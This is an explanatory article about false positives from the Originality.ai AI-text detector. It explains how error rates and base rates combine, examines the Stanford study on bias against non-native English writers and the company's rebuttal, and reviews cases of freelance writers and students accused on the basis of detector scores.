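# Originality.ai false positives: writers accused of using AI, and the question of bias against non-native English writers

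## How Originality.ai scores a text and what a false positive is

Originality.ai is a Canadian company that sells an AI detector, software that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-written. A freelance writer whose client runs every draft through the software can lose the fee or the job over one false positive, and writers have reported such losses since 2023. A Stanford team reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) that detectors wrongly flagged most of a sample of essays by people writing in a second language. Originality.ai disputes that its product has any such bias.

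The detector went on sale on 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jonathan Gillham, the founder and chief executive, had spent years running content marketing businesses, which supply websites with articles meant to rank high in search results. According to Gillham's *A History of AI Detectors* (2026), the company built the detector because people were already using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to mass-produce web articles, and the publishers and agencies buying them needed a practical way to check what they were paying for. At launch a scan cost a penny per 100 words. SiliconANGLE's *Startup says it can reliably detect AI-generated content* (2022) reported more than 1,000 paying customers after two weeks, including users from 15 universities. Universities were not the intended market. In its reply to the Stanford team, *Are AI Checkers Biased Against Non-Native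 English Speakers?*, the company stressed that it had trained the detector on web content and not on academic papers, though it released a model for educators in September 2025.

### From a text to a score

According to Gillham's *How Does AI Content Detection Work?* (2026), the company's engineers built the detector in two stages. They first trained a new language model on 160 gigabytes of text, using a technique similar to a published method called ELECTRA. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) describes ELECTRA as a method in which a small model replaces some of the words in a passage and a second model, the discriminator, learns to pick out the replacements. The engineers kept the discriminator and trained it further, a step called fine-tuning, on millions of samples labelled as human or AI until its output separated the two. The AI samples came from many models and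 settings. The engineers also adjusted some of the generating models on real prose so that their samples would be closer to human writing and harder to identify.

That account of the training describes an earlier model. Versions 5.0 and 5.0 Max, on sale since October 2026, give an estimate for the whole document and use a separate model to highlight individual sentences.

Originality.ai gives the client a statistical judgement of whether a draft more closely resembles the AI samples or the human samples from training. There is no source document to check this judgement against. The company's plagiarism checker compares a draft with indexed web pages and, as Gillham's *Patented Breakthrough Technology* (2026) explains, lists the matching phrases with the websites they came from, so an editor can check them. An AI flag comes with coloured sentences and a percentage. Gillham writes in *Is That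 Text AI or Not* (2026) that nobody can turn the underlying patterns into a simple list of reasons for a flag. In the first weeks, he told SiliconANGLE that he did not know exactly how the algorithm worked and that his confidence came from its results on test samples.

*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues that nobody can verify a detector's result, because the detector supplies no other evidence, and that putting AI detection inside plagiarism software draws a false parallel between two very different tools. Originality.ai offers both checks in one dashboard. The objection seems right for a single draft, but anyone can run the software on many drafts of known origin and count how often it errs. All the error rates that vendors and researchers publish come from such counts. Problems arise when someone applies one of these rates to a single draft.

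Originality.ai has changed what its AI score, a percentage, means. *Most Common Reasons for False Positives With Originality* (Originality.ai, 2025) defined it as confidence, so a score of 90% meant that the tool was 90% confident that AI had played some part in the text, perhaps only in the editing. In version 5.0, the score estimates how much of the text is AI-generated, so 30% "Likely AI" means roughly 30% of it. Clients and writers had confused the two meanings by 2024, and the company's guide to scores still contains both, with the new definition in the body and the word "confidence" in a comparison table. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical treatment of AI detection, warns that the percentage sign does not show which quantity a detector reports. Even a true probability would depend on the mix of human and AI texts the developers used to calibrate it.

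### Detectors that rely on perplexity

Many detectors work without labelled examples. They take an existing language model and measure the perplexity of a text, that is, how surprising its words are to that model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A text has a perplexity of 10 if every word in it had a one in ten probability, and 100 if every word had a one in a hundred probability. AI models tend to produce likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and a detector that relies on perplexity flags text that scores below a cut-off.

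People write predictable prose too. Writers with smaller vocabularies, or those following the conventions of a technical field, use the likely word more often, and Liang and colleagues thought this probably caused the false flags they recorded. Originality.ai does not describe its detector as a perplexity test, but this protects such writers less than it may seem to. If the AI samples in the training set were more predictable than the human samples, a classifier can learn to use predictability to tell them apart. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) make the general point in *Style as a Confound* that trained classifiers may learn a mixture of origin and writing style.

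Tests of research detectors support this, though neither of the two described here included Originality.ai. Baidya and colleagues trained five classifiers on questions answered by people and by AI. On held-out texts from the same collection, most of the classifiers almost always gave AI answers higher AI scores than human ones, and did so much more reliably than the perplexity detectors. All five got worse on a different collection, with AI answers from a different model. The most fragile, DeBERTa-v3, gave human-written answers an average AI score of 0.22 on the familiar collection and 0.85 on the unfamiliar one. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors over academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, most of them written before ChatGPT was released. The share of these human texts labelled as AI ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. The three trained classifiers flagged roughly 17%, 88%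 and 93%, while one detector that compares the probabilities of two language models flagged almost none. So the method alone does not predict how many false positives a product will produce, and finding out requires testing the product on the kind of text its customers scan.

### The four outcomes and their rates

Such a test takes texts of known origin and sorts the results into four groups.

| | Detector labels it AI | Detector labels it human |
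|---|---|---|
| An AI model wrote the text | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| A person wrote the text | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three figures follow from the counts:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI-written.
- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of AI-written texts that it labels as AI-written.
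- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all texts that it labels correctly.

Gillham's *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* (2026) sets out the same definitions and warns readers not to trust a single accuracy number without context. The advice is sound, because accuracy combines missed AI texts, which harm clients who pay for work nobody did, with false positives, which harm writers.

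None of the three figures measures how likely a flag is to be wrong, which is what a client who sees one wants to know. Suppose an agency scans 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. The company has published that false positive rate for one of its models. The detector flags 99 of the AI-written articles and about 25 of the 900 human-written ones. About 20% of the 124 flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector's accuracy in this example is above 97%.

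The company has published 0.5% for another model. Then only four or five human articles get a flag, and about 4% of all flags are wrong. The mix of articles matters as much as the detector, as the same sums show when half of the 1,000 articles are AI-written:

| AI-written articles | False positive rate | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
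| 100 of 1,000 | 2.8% | 99 | about 25 | about 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 99 | 4 or 5 | about 4% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 2.8% | 495 | 14 | about 2.8% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 495 | 2 or 3 | about 0.5% |

In general, if a is the share of AI-written articles, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + ad].

The false positive rate is therefore not the same thing as the chance that a flagged writer is innocent, which also depends on the share of articles that are AI-written. The two are nearly equal when half the articles are AI-written and the detection rate is close to 100%, which may be why people confuse them. With a false positive rate of 2.8% and a detection rate of 99%, half of all flags are wrong once the AI share drops to about 2.8%. At an agency where nobody uses AI, every flag is wrong, however good the detector is.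 Schnell considers a weaker detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays, and finds that the chance of a flag being correct rises from about 16% to 95% as the AI share rises from 1% to 50%.

A client rarely knows what share of its writers' texts is AI-generated. That share is also the wrong starting point for a writer the client knows something about. Ten years of similar work from before ChatGPT make AI use less likely before anyone runs a scan, and a sudden change of style makes it more likely. The company's measurement guide gives the formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, but lists it among the metrics the company does not use on their own. This is reasonable, because precision on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts would be of little use to an agency with a different mix, but it leaves clients to calculate for themselves how likely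 a flag is to be right.

Small false positive rates also add up over a career. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* makes this point about students and their essays. A freelance writer who submits 50 articles to a detector with a 2.8% false positive rate has about a 76% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.5%, the chance is about 22%. Both figures assume that the articles are independent, which they probably aren't. A writer whose style resembles the AI samples will be flagged repeatedly, while a colleague may never be flagged.

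### Texts prone to false flags

Better engineering can lower these rates but cannot, in all likelihood, bring them to zero. Schnell derives the limit. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI model does. Even a perfect detector, one that knew both numbers for every possible text, could only pick the likelier source. With equal numbers of human and AI texts its error rate would be

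½ × Σ min( P_H(x), P_A(x) ),

which is half the overlap between the two kinds of writing. It reaches zero only if no text that a person might write could also come from an AI model. A vendor can move the cut-off so that fewer human texts get a flag, but short of improving the detector itself, the price is that more AI texts pass.

Originality.ai has named several kinds of human writing that its detector can mistake for AI text. Edited text comes first, because grammar tools such as Grammarly can raise a score, and short passages come second. For the company's page *Most Common Reasons for False Positives With Originality*, a staff member wrote a 50-word introduction to a blog post, and it got an AI score of 79%. The page recommends scanning at least 100 words, and preferably the entire piece, because an extract gives the software less text to analyze.

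Originality.ai is also less reliable on formulaic writing. The same staff member's conclusion to an article scored 69%, though at 107 words it was above the recommended minimum length. The page also mentions five-paragraph essays, recipes, articles full of statistics, scientific papers and lists of works cited. Those two scores come from single trials on models the company has since retired, so they are examples of the problem rather than a measure of it. But nearly every article a web writer sells has an introduction and a conclusion, and an editor who pastes in only the opening paragraph is testing a text that is both short and formulaic.

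Originality.ai's detector can mistake older English for AI writing because its engineers trained it on modern writing. The company names the King James Bible and the Constitution as texts that may be falsely flagged, although the parts of *Romeo and Juliet* and the Sherlock Holmes stories that its staff tested scored as entirely human. Gillham's *AI Detector False Positives* (2026) also lists strange formatting, which can cause some detectors to mistake human text for AI text or the reverse.

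A published false positive rate is an average over the texts the testers chose. If they used full-length modern articles, the true rate for 50-word product descriptions could be many times higher. The help page suggests scanning three to five works by the same author, each at least 100 words long, before drawing any conclusion from a high score.

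## The 2023 Stanford study of non-native English writers, the company's reply and later tests

In March 2023, less than four months after Originality.ai's detector went on sale, Liang and colleagues tested it on human-written essays, along with detectors from OpenAI, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag and Quill.org. The non-native writing was 91 practice essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), an exam that foreign applicants to American universities take. Chinese students had posted them on a test preparation forum by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot have written them. The comparison group was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14.

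On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the 91 TOEFL essays (390 of 637 verdicts) and 5.19% of the American ones (32 of 616). Running every essay through several detectors, as a teacher did with five in The Hechinger Report's *It's easy to fool ChatGPT detectors*, would have helped the TOEFL writers very little. All seven detectors in the Stanford study flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so a teacher who acted only on unanimous flags would still have accused one in five of the writers. Acting on any single flag would have meant accusing nearly all of them, since at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays.

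The team then asked GPT-4 to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and ran the detectors again. The average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

ChatGPT did the rewriting both times, which makes the second result hard to interpret. Some of the flags on the simplified American essays may have correctly identified ChatGPT's wording. The first result does not have this problem, because AI rewriting should have raised the TOEFL essays' scores and they fell instead.

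Perplexity measurements supported the team's view that predictable wording caused the false flags. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, and using GPT-4 to enrich the vocabulary raised the perplexity of the whole set. To see whether the same held for experienced writers, the team measured the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote more predictable abstracts (p = 0.035). The difference remained after the team adjusted for reviewers' ratings (p = 0.033), so weaker papers do not seem to be the reason. The abstracts give only modest support, because both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, an author's country is a rough guide to their first language,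 and the check measured perplexity, not false flags.

"GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" describes itself as a pilot study with small samples. Most of the detectors it tested ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the paper leaves open whether newer models would produce the same bias. It also found that most essays written by ChatGPT evaded the detectors after ChatGPT was asked to rewrite them in literary language.

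### Originality.ai's rate in the study

False positive rates varied widely between detectors. AI Weirdness' *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*, a blog post from the time, gives the rates in the published chart as 48% to 76% for the non-native writers and 0% to 12% for the native ones. The team also released the individual predictions. A student's analysis of that data, *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*, gives Originality.ai a false positive rate of 75.8% on the TOEFL essays (69 of 91), compared with 51.6% for GPTZero and 48.4% for ZeroGPT.

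Originality.ai had the highest false positive rate of the seven detectors on non-native writing. Its rate on the American essays was at most about 12%, a gap of more than 60 percentage points. Predictable wording may partly explain the gap, even though Originality.ai is a trained classifier. Its training on web content may also contribute, since practice essays for an English exam are not much like web articles.

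### Gillham's four criticisms

Originality.ai published its reply, *Are AI Checkers Biased Against Non-Native English Speakers?*, under Gillham's name. He criticizes the sample, the comparison group, the handling of AI-polished essays and the age of the detector version, and reports the company's own test.

He is right that 91 essays from one forum cannot represent non-native English writing. The writers were Chinese students preparing for a single exam, and a professional copywriter in Lagos or Manila may write very differently. But while a small sample makes the rate imprecise, it doesn't explain a rate this high. With 69 of 91 essays flagged, the 95% confidence interval for essays of this kind runs from about 66% to 83%.

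The shortness of the essays is a better reason for caution, though Gillham does not mention it. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, pointed out that all 91 essays were under 150 words. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers in its own tests only for texts below its 300-word minimum. The Stanford figures may therefore overstate the risk for a full-length article. They are still relevant to people who sell short texts such as product descriptions, and length alone is unlikely to explain why changing the essays' vocabulary changed the rates so much.

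Gillham's point about age is a good one, because a 13-year-old's school essay differs from a university applicant's exam practice in topic, vocabulary and number of spelling mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show that first language explains the whole gap. But in an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues had compared the same TOEFL essays with 70 American college application essays, whose writers would have been much closer in age to the TOEFL candidates. The detectors made almost no mistakes on those either. That comparison is imperfect too, because most of the 70 came from a website's collection of successful applications and had probably been through many drafts. The choice of comparison group affects only the size of the gap, and Originality.ai's 69 flags on the TOEFL essays were errors with either group.

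Gillham considers the polished essays in the rewriting test mislabelled, because Liang and colleagues still counted the TOEFL essays as human-written after GPT-4 had reworked their vocabulary. Pangram, which also sells a detector, makes the same complaint. It is debatable whether such a text is still the student's own work, but this does not affect the 61.22% figure, which comes from the unedited essays. Accepting the criticism makes the detectors look worse, because it means they flagged 61% of the human essays and only 12% of the AI-edited ones.

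Gillham's last criticism is that the study used version 1.1 of a product that had since changed. This is fair, since a result from March 2023 describes only the detectors of that time. The company later ran version 1.4 on the study's data. Gillham reports that it labelled as AI 100% of the college essays and scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written and of the TOEFL essays that GPT-4 had polished. He gives no new false positive rate for the 91 unaltered TOEFL essays, which were the whole basis of the bias claim. He says only that version 2.0 was right "nearly 100%" of the time on AI and human writing across all the data sets. If the new rate on those 91 essays was low, publishing it would have been the simplest way to answer the study.

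Two other passages in the reply suggest that the company considered the problem real. Gillham writes that for an academic version the company would train on more TOEFL essays "to avoid this problem". He also suggests that some non-native writers are flagged because they use many AI-assisted tools at once, such as grammar checkers and content optimizers, a habit he calls "cyborg writing". That may well explain some later cases, but it doesn't explain well why essays from 2020 or earlier were flagged, or why they got far fewer flags after GPT-4 edited them.

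Liang and colleagues had noted the paradox that non-native writers might need AI tools to keep their writing from looking AI-generated. Using GPT-4 for this would not work with version 1.4, which labeled every GPT-4-polished essay as AI.

### The company's test on IELTS essays

For its own test, the company collected essays written for IELTS, another English exam for non-native speakers, from the data-sharing site Kaggle and other sources. The detector labelled 81 of the 1,607 essays as AI, a false positive rate of 5.04%. Gillham concluded that the Stanford findings were invalid and that AI detectors, Originality.ai's in particular, "do not exhibit bias towards non-native English authors".

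The test cannot support that conclusion. Bias here means a higher false positive rate for non-native writers than for comparable native writers. The company tested no native writers, although Gillham faults the Stanford team for using an unsuitable comparison group.

In the reply, Gillham puts the detector's general false positive rate at less than 2.5% after its latest update, about half the rate on the IELTS essays. A sample of 1,607 is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. The comparison is rough and does not prove bias, though it points towards it, because the two figures come from different kinds of text and may come from different versions of the detector.

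The IELTS result is still partly good news for non-native writers, because the 5% rate is far below 76% and comes from a much larger sample. The company did not publish the one figure that would show how much of the fall came from a better model and how much from different essays.

### Later tests with other detectors

The reply also cites a paper in *Computers & Education* by Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li (2024), who found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers in essays from a large writing exam. Gillham presents this as agreement with the company's own findings about AI detectors in general, but the sentence he quotes is about "our carefully constructed detectors", which the researchers had built themselves. They showed that a detector without this bias was possible, at least for one exam, but their result is not direct evidence about the detector Originality.ai was selling.

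More recent work suggests that the gap depends on the language as well as the detector. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech with two detectors of their own and the commercial detector Plagramme. Learners of Czech wrote less predictably than native-speaking schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so. The mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has many word endings. None of the three detectors was consistently biased against the learners. Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the children's.

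Al Ali and colleagues then gave Plagramme the original English essays from the Stanford study. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. They regard this as notable progress, since the best of the seven detectors tested in 2023 flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. It is, but 23.1% is still a terrible error rate for the people wrongly flagged. The cause of the gap between the two groups is also unclear. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with how predictable the wording was, so a detector can show the gap even if it doesn't rely on perplexity. The age difference between the groups could explain some of it, as in 2023.

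GPTZero's *ESL and AI detection* reports that the company's version 5.0 flagged none of the same 91 essays. The essays have been public since 2023, and any vendor can train or adjust a detector on them, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, Originality.ai's reply gives no such figure for its own detector.

The groups in all these comparisons differ in more than language, which is a weakness. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring 135,389 manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to an academic editing service, before and after a native-speaking editor worked on each one. The author and subject stayed the same, and the service's rules forbade editors to use AI for rewriting.

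Editing lowered the scores from some detectors and raised those from others, whereas it should have lowered them all if detectors simply penalized non-native English. Among the manuscripts from before 2023, editing cut the false positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. More heavily edited manuscripts tended to show larger shifts in both directions, although for 6 of the 13 detectors the overall effect was too small to matter in practice. The Stanford team's finding that more native-sounding English lowers the risk therefore does not hold for every detector, and a freelancer who pays for professional editing cannot know in advance whether it will help.

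### Later tests of Originality.ai

Hadra et al. tested Originality.ai's and Turnitin's detectors on 192 texts, including some by students of English as a foreign language. Originality.ai was more accurate on texts by professional authors than on the students' texts, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). As in the Stanford study, the groups differed in more than first language. Professionals and students also differ in skill and experience, which could also explain the result.

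*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) used a better-matched set of texts. It included 72 abstracts from journal articles published by 2021, half by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries and half by authors in countries where most people do not speak English. The two halves had equal numbers from each of nine journals. ChatGPT and Gemini each wrote an abstract from every title, adding 144 AI texts. Pratama tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, but not Originality.ai.

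The company ran the same texts through its own detector and published the results as *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*. The title could mislead, because the peer review covered Pratama's paper, not the company's addition to it. The company tested two models it sold from 2024 to September 2026: Lite, which tolerated light AI editing, and Turbo, for clients who allowed no AI. It reported accuracy of 98.61% for Lite and 97.69% for Turbo, which works out to three and five errors on 216 texts.

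Lite missed one AI abstract and wrongly flagged two human ones. Turbo missed nothing, so all five of its errors were false positives, a rate of 6.9% on the 72 human abstracts. That rate is not among the key findings the company lists, which give Turbo's accuracy and the absence of missed AI texts. The company's separate figures for non-native authors make it possible to work out how the errors fell:

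| Detector | Non-native authors' abstracts flagged (of 36) | Native authors' abstracts flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0 | 0 |
| ZeroGPT | 5 | 7 |
| DetectGPT | 13 | 10 |
| Originality.ai Lite | 1 | 1 |
| Originality.ai Turbo | 1 | 4 |

This is the best evidence in the company's favour, and it is better than the IELTS test because it includes native writers. Neither model made more mistakes on the non-native authors' abstracts, and Turbo made more on the native authors'. The samples are tiny, however, and one false flag in 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. The authors were also published academics whose abstracts had passed peer review, and they probably wrote much better English than a student practising for the TOEFL. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a 2026 overview from a British higher education think tank, concludes that false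 positive rates are worst for students who learned English later. That may be true of students, but these abstracts show no sign of a consistent pattern.

GPTZero did show a gap between native and non-native authors after Pratama asked ChatGPT and Gemini to make the human abstracts clearer and easier to read. It gave these AI-assisted versions an average AI score of 45% when the author was non-native and 31% when the author was native. It labelled 18 of 72 non-native versions as entirely AI, compared with 8 of 72 native ones. The other two detectors showed no significant difference in average scores.

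Originality.ai's models gave the AI-assisted abstracts much higher scores, averaging 97.09% for Turbo and 81.6% for Lite. The company counts this as a success, and it was one by the company's definition at the time, when a score meant confidence that AI had played some part. But these were still people's own abstracts with the language improved, and 81.6% is a high score from a model meant to tolerate light editing. The published averages do not separate native from non-native authors. Even if the two groups scored the same, a client who takes such a score to mean that AI wrote the text would wrongly accuse more non-native authors because, as Pratama notes, they are far more likely to use AI to improve their English.

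## Writers and students accused on detector scores, 2023 to 2024, and Gillham's answers

Freelance writers were losing work over detector scores by 2023. The fullest account is Thomas Germain's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*, which the technology site Gizmodo published in June 2024. Germain interviewed copywriters who had lost jobs, Gillham, and several of Gillham's critics. Most of what we know about the individual cases comes from the writers themselves. Of the three cases described in most detail, only one clearly involved Originality.ai.

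### Three writers who lost work

Kimberly Gasuras, a local journalist in Bucyrus, Ohio, who had been a news reporter for 24 years, earned extra money writing blog posts for small and midsize companies through the freelance platform WriterAccess. In mid-2023 her income fell as some clients switched to ChatGPT. Then WriterAccess told her it had checked her work with "Originality" and flagged it as AI. She told Germain that she doesn't use AI, and that she wrote back to defend herself but never got a reply. Because Originality.ai charges for scans, she began running her drafts through other detectors before submitting them. A few months later WriterAccess suspended her account for, as she recalls, "excessive use of AI".

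WriterAccess did not respond to Germain's request for comment, so the writer's scores and the platform's reasons remain unknown. WriterAccess does state in an undated FAQ that its scores come from Originality.ai. Mind Matters (2024), a news and commentary site, retold the story and blamed the detector outright for the loss of her job. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the warning named Originality.ai but the suspension notice, as she describes it, named no tool.

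Under the rules in the FAQ, which may differ from those in 2023, WriterAccess returned orders with high scores to the writer for revision before the client saw them. Writers who had used no AI could ask the Help Desk for a review, and staff could override the score if an industry or a writing style was causing the problem. A false positive still took up the writer's time, and WriterAccess paid nothing extra for the revision. It also penalized writers who failed to deliver an order they had accepted.

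Germain's second case is a copywriter, also from Ohio, whom he calls Mark. Mark had worked with a client for three years when he got an email saying that his latest article had scored a "95% likelihood of AI generation" on a detector that Germain does not name. Mark sent the client the Google Doc where he had drafted the article, with timestamps showing how the text had developed, but the relationship still broke down. He says he lost 90% of his income and took a maintenance job at a local store.

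The third, older case comes from Authory, which told the story of a freelancer it calls Michael Berben. The aggregator Best of AI (2023) dates the post to 1 November 2023. Berben's main client had started using a detector, which gave his recent articles a 95% likelihood of being AI-generated. The client then scanned his earlier work, got scores between 65% and 95%, and ended the contract immediately. Berben shared his full Google Docs history, without success. When he contacted the detector company, it told him to open an account, buy credits and test the articles himself. Authory does not name that company either. Authory has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells writers a portfolio service that includes a "Human Writer Certificate".

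Berben's story closely resembles Mark's. Both include three years of work, a 95% score, a rejected Google Docs history and the loss of most of the writer's income. The names are pseudonyms, and the two men may be the same person. It would be unwise to count them as two independent cases, or to count either against Originality.ai.

Elna Cain, a freelance writer who teaches others, reports in *Clients are Checking for AI-Generated Content and Accusing Freelance Writers* that a client dropped one of her students over a score above 90% from an unnamed tool. One of her own articles scored 54% AI on Originality.ai, entirely human on GPTZero and 90% human on a third detector. She could paste only 1,000 of its 3,000 words into Originality.ai, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the differing scores show why Gasuras could not use other detectors to predict what WriterAccess would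 see.

In *The Best AI Detection Tools of 2023*, the content company Verblio wrote that it was running every submission through Originality.ai. Another platform, ContentWriters, added the detector to its system in 2023, according to MediaPost's *ContentWriters Adds AI Editing Service*. ContentWriters promised that staff would investigate high scores before drawing conclusions and would remove only writers who used AI repeatedly, a more careful policy than the treatment Mark and Berben describe. The policy protects writers only if staff look at evidence other than more scores from the same detector.

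### Student cases

Reporters have described many accusations against students, but the cases that name a detector involve products other than Originality.ai. *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) describes how Moira Olmsted received a zero for a reading summary at Central Methodist University in 2023. She says her teacher had used Turnitin. After Olmsted explained that she is autistic and writes formulaically, the university changed the grade but warned her about any further flag. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, spent a year on academic probation after Turnitin flagged her essay. She says she used only Grammarly's basic corrections on it.

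The case of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, involved GPTZero. Mollenkamp reports in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple With 'False Positives'?* (2023) that the university cleared him after he produced the log of changes to his Google Doc. In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a lawsuit described by the law firm Steptoe, a student successfully challenged an accusation based partly on a 100% AI score from Turnitin.

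A search found no student cases that depended on an Originality.ai score. Some may exist, because accusers do not always name their tools. A professor at Berkeley College in New York, for example, told a student only that "every tool I tried" had produced the same result. The lack of known cases is probably due more to the company's customers, who were mainly web publishers, than to a lower error rate. When Davalos and Yin tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 college application essays from the summer before ChatGPT's release, the two detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them, similar to the rates Gillham was quoting for Originality.ai.

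### What clients thought the scores meant

Germain ran an article he had written himself through Originality.ai and got "70% Original" and "30% AI". At the time, this meant 70% confidence that a person had written the text, so the result was correct and not a false positive. But a reader could easily conclude that a chatbot had written 30% of the article, particularly as the software also highlighted suspicious sentences. A client who insisted on "100% original" would still have rejected it.

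Several writers told Germain that they had argued with clients over this. The company did explain the score below each result, and WriterAccess, Verblio and ContentWriters explained it correctly to their own users. In July 2024, on the 8th Layer Insights podcast episode *Can You Really Tell if Something is Written by an AI?* (2024), Gillham called the problem probably one of the most common misunderstandings of detectors. But his own explanation was not entirely clear, because he described an 80% score first as the probability that AI was "involved in the creation" of a document, then as 80% confidence that AI "created" it. These are very different accusations to make against a writer who has accepted a few rewording suggestions from an editing tool.

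The highlighting also caused confusion because it could contradict the overall score. The podcast's host, Perry Carpenter, had scanned a text that the software scored as 100% human overall, even though it coloured every sentence as at least 90% likely to be AI. Gillham explained that the highlighting came from a separate model that scored very short passages, and he described the detector's accuracy below 50 words as "flip of a coin terrible". The company had released an update the week before to reduce such contradictions, but he said the trade-off between detail and accuracy would remain. A client who sent a writer the coloured sentences as evidence was therefore relying on the least reliable part of the result.

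### The 98.8% and 2.8% figures

In 2024 the company advertised an accuracy of 98.8% and a false positive rate of 2.8% for its current version. Germain pointed out that these add up to more than 100%. They can, because accuracy is measured on all the texts in a test and the false positive rate only on the human-written ones.

The two figures cannot both come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. In a test with 1,000 of each, a false positive rate of 2.8% means 28 errors on the human texts. Even if the detector caught every AI text, it would be right about 1,972 of the 2,000, an accuracy of 98.6%. Both figures could come from a single test only if no more than about 43% of its texts were human. Gillham told Germain that the figures came from two different tests, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

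The company's announcement, *Originality.AI Launches Version 3.0* (2024), reports the 98.8% accuracy on its "toughest testing dataset" but doesn't describe what was in it. If the dataset consisted mostly of AI texts, the figure is close to a detection rate and is little help in judging a writer's risk of a false flag. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 90.2%, a large improvement for clients worried about AI text, but the false positive rate fell only from 2.9% to 2.8%, or from 29 to 28 wrongly flagged texts in every 1,000 written by humans.

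Debora Weber-Wulff, a Berlin professor who co-wrote a paper on how well detectors work, told Germain that the details of Originality.ai's method "were not that clear". That criticism is fair for the 98.8% figure. She also said that detector companies sell "snake oil", which is harder to defend, since a product can identify most AI text and still be unsafe as the sole basis for dismissing someone. Originality.ai had published a test dataset and a free tool for comparing detectors. Gillham had also offered to bet OpenAI, or anyone else who doubted detectors, on the results from a new dataset, with the loser of each verdict donating to charity. Nobody had accepted by July 2024. Such a bet would test the error rate but could not show whether Gasuras or Mark had used AI.

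Another critic, Bars Juhasz, called the industry's claims of 99% accuracy impossible and said that even this figure would mean one false flag for every 100 people. Juhasz has a commercial interest in the argument because he co-founded Undetectable AI, which sells software for getting AI text past detectors. He also wrongly assumes that 99% accuracy implies a 1% false positive rate. At Originality.ai's own false positive rate of 2.8%, nearly three in every 100 human-written articles would be flagged.

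### The Grammarly dispute

Writers, experts and detector companies told Germain that using Grammarly, a tool for correcting and rewording text, could get human writing flagged. Some writers said platforms had required them to use it and then fired them. Germain confirmed the details but withheld the platforms' names because the writers had signed non-disclosure agreements. Jenny Maxwell, Grammarly's head of education, replied that there was "no evidence" linking AI flags to Grammarly's suggestions. She said suggestions such as its clarity rewrites did not use generative AI, and that its separate features for generating text "should and would" trigger a detector.

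Tests support part of her answer. Davalos and Yin found that spelling and grammar corrections only marginally affected AI scores, while asking Grammarly to "improve" an essay could change its result from 100% human to 100% AI. In *Is Grammarly Considered AI-generated Content?*, the detector company Copyleaks reports that its detector flagged none of 1,000 human essays edited with Grammarly's correctness and clarity suggestions. It flagged 31.6% of 500 essays rewritten with the "Improve" feature, mostly those that had changed the most.

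Despite those results, Grammarly may still cause false positives on Originality.ai. Copyleaks points out that in a smaller test, Originality.ai's detector flagged 20% of texts containing only Grammarly's basic corrections, while Copyleaks' own detector flagged none of them. Copyleaks is a competitor and the sample was small, but Originality.ai's help page, *Most Common Reasons for False Positives With Originality*, also advises people to avoid Grammarly and even Microsoft Word's editor. Maxwell's blanket denial was therefore wrong, at least for this detector.

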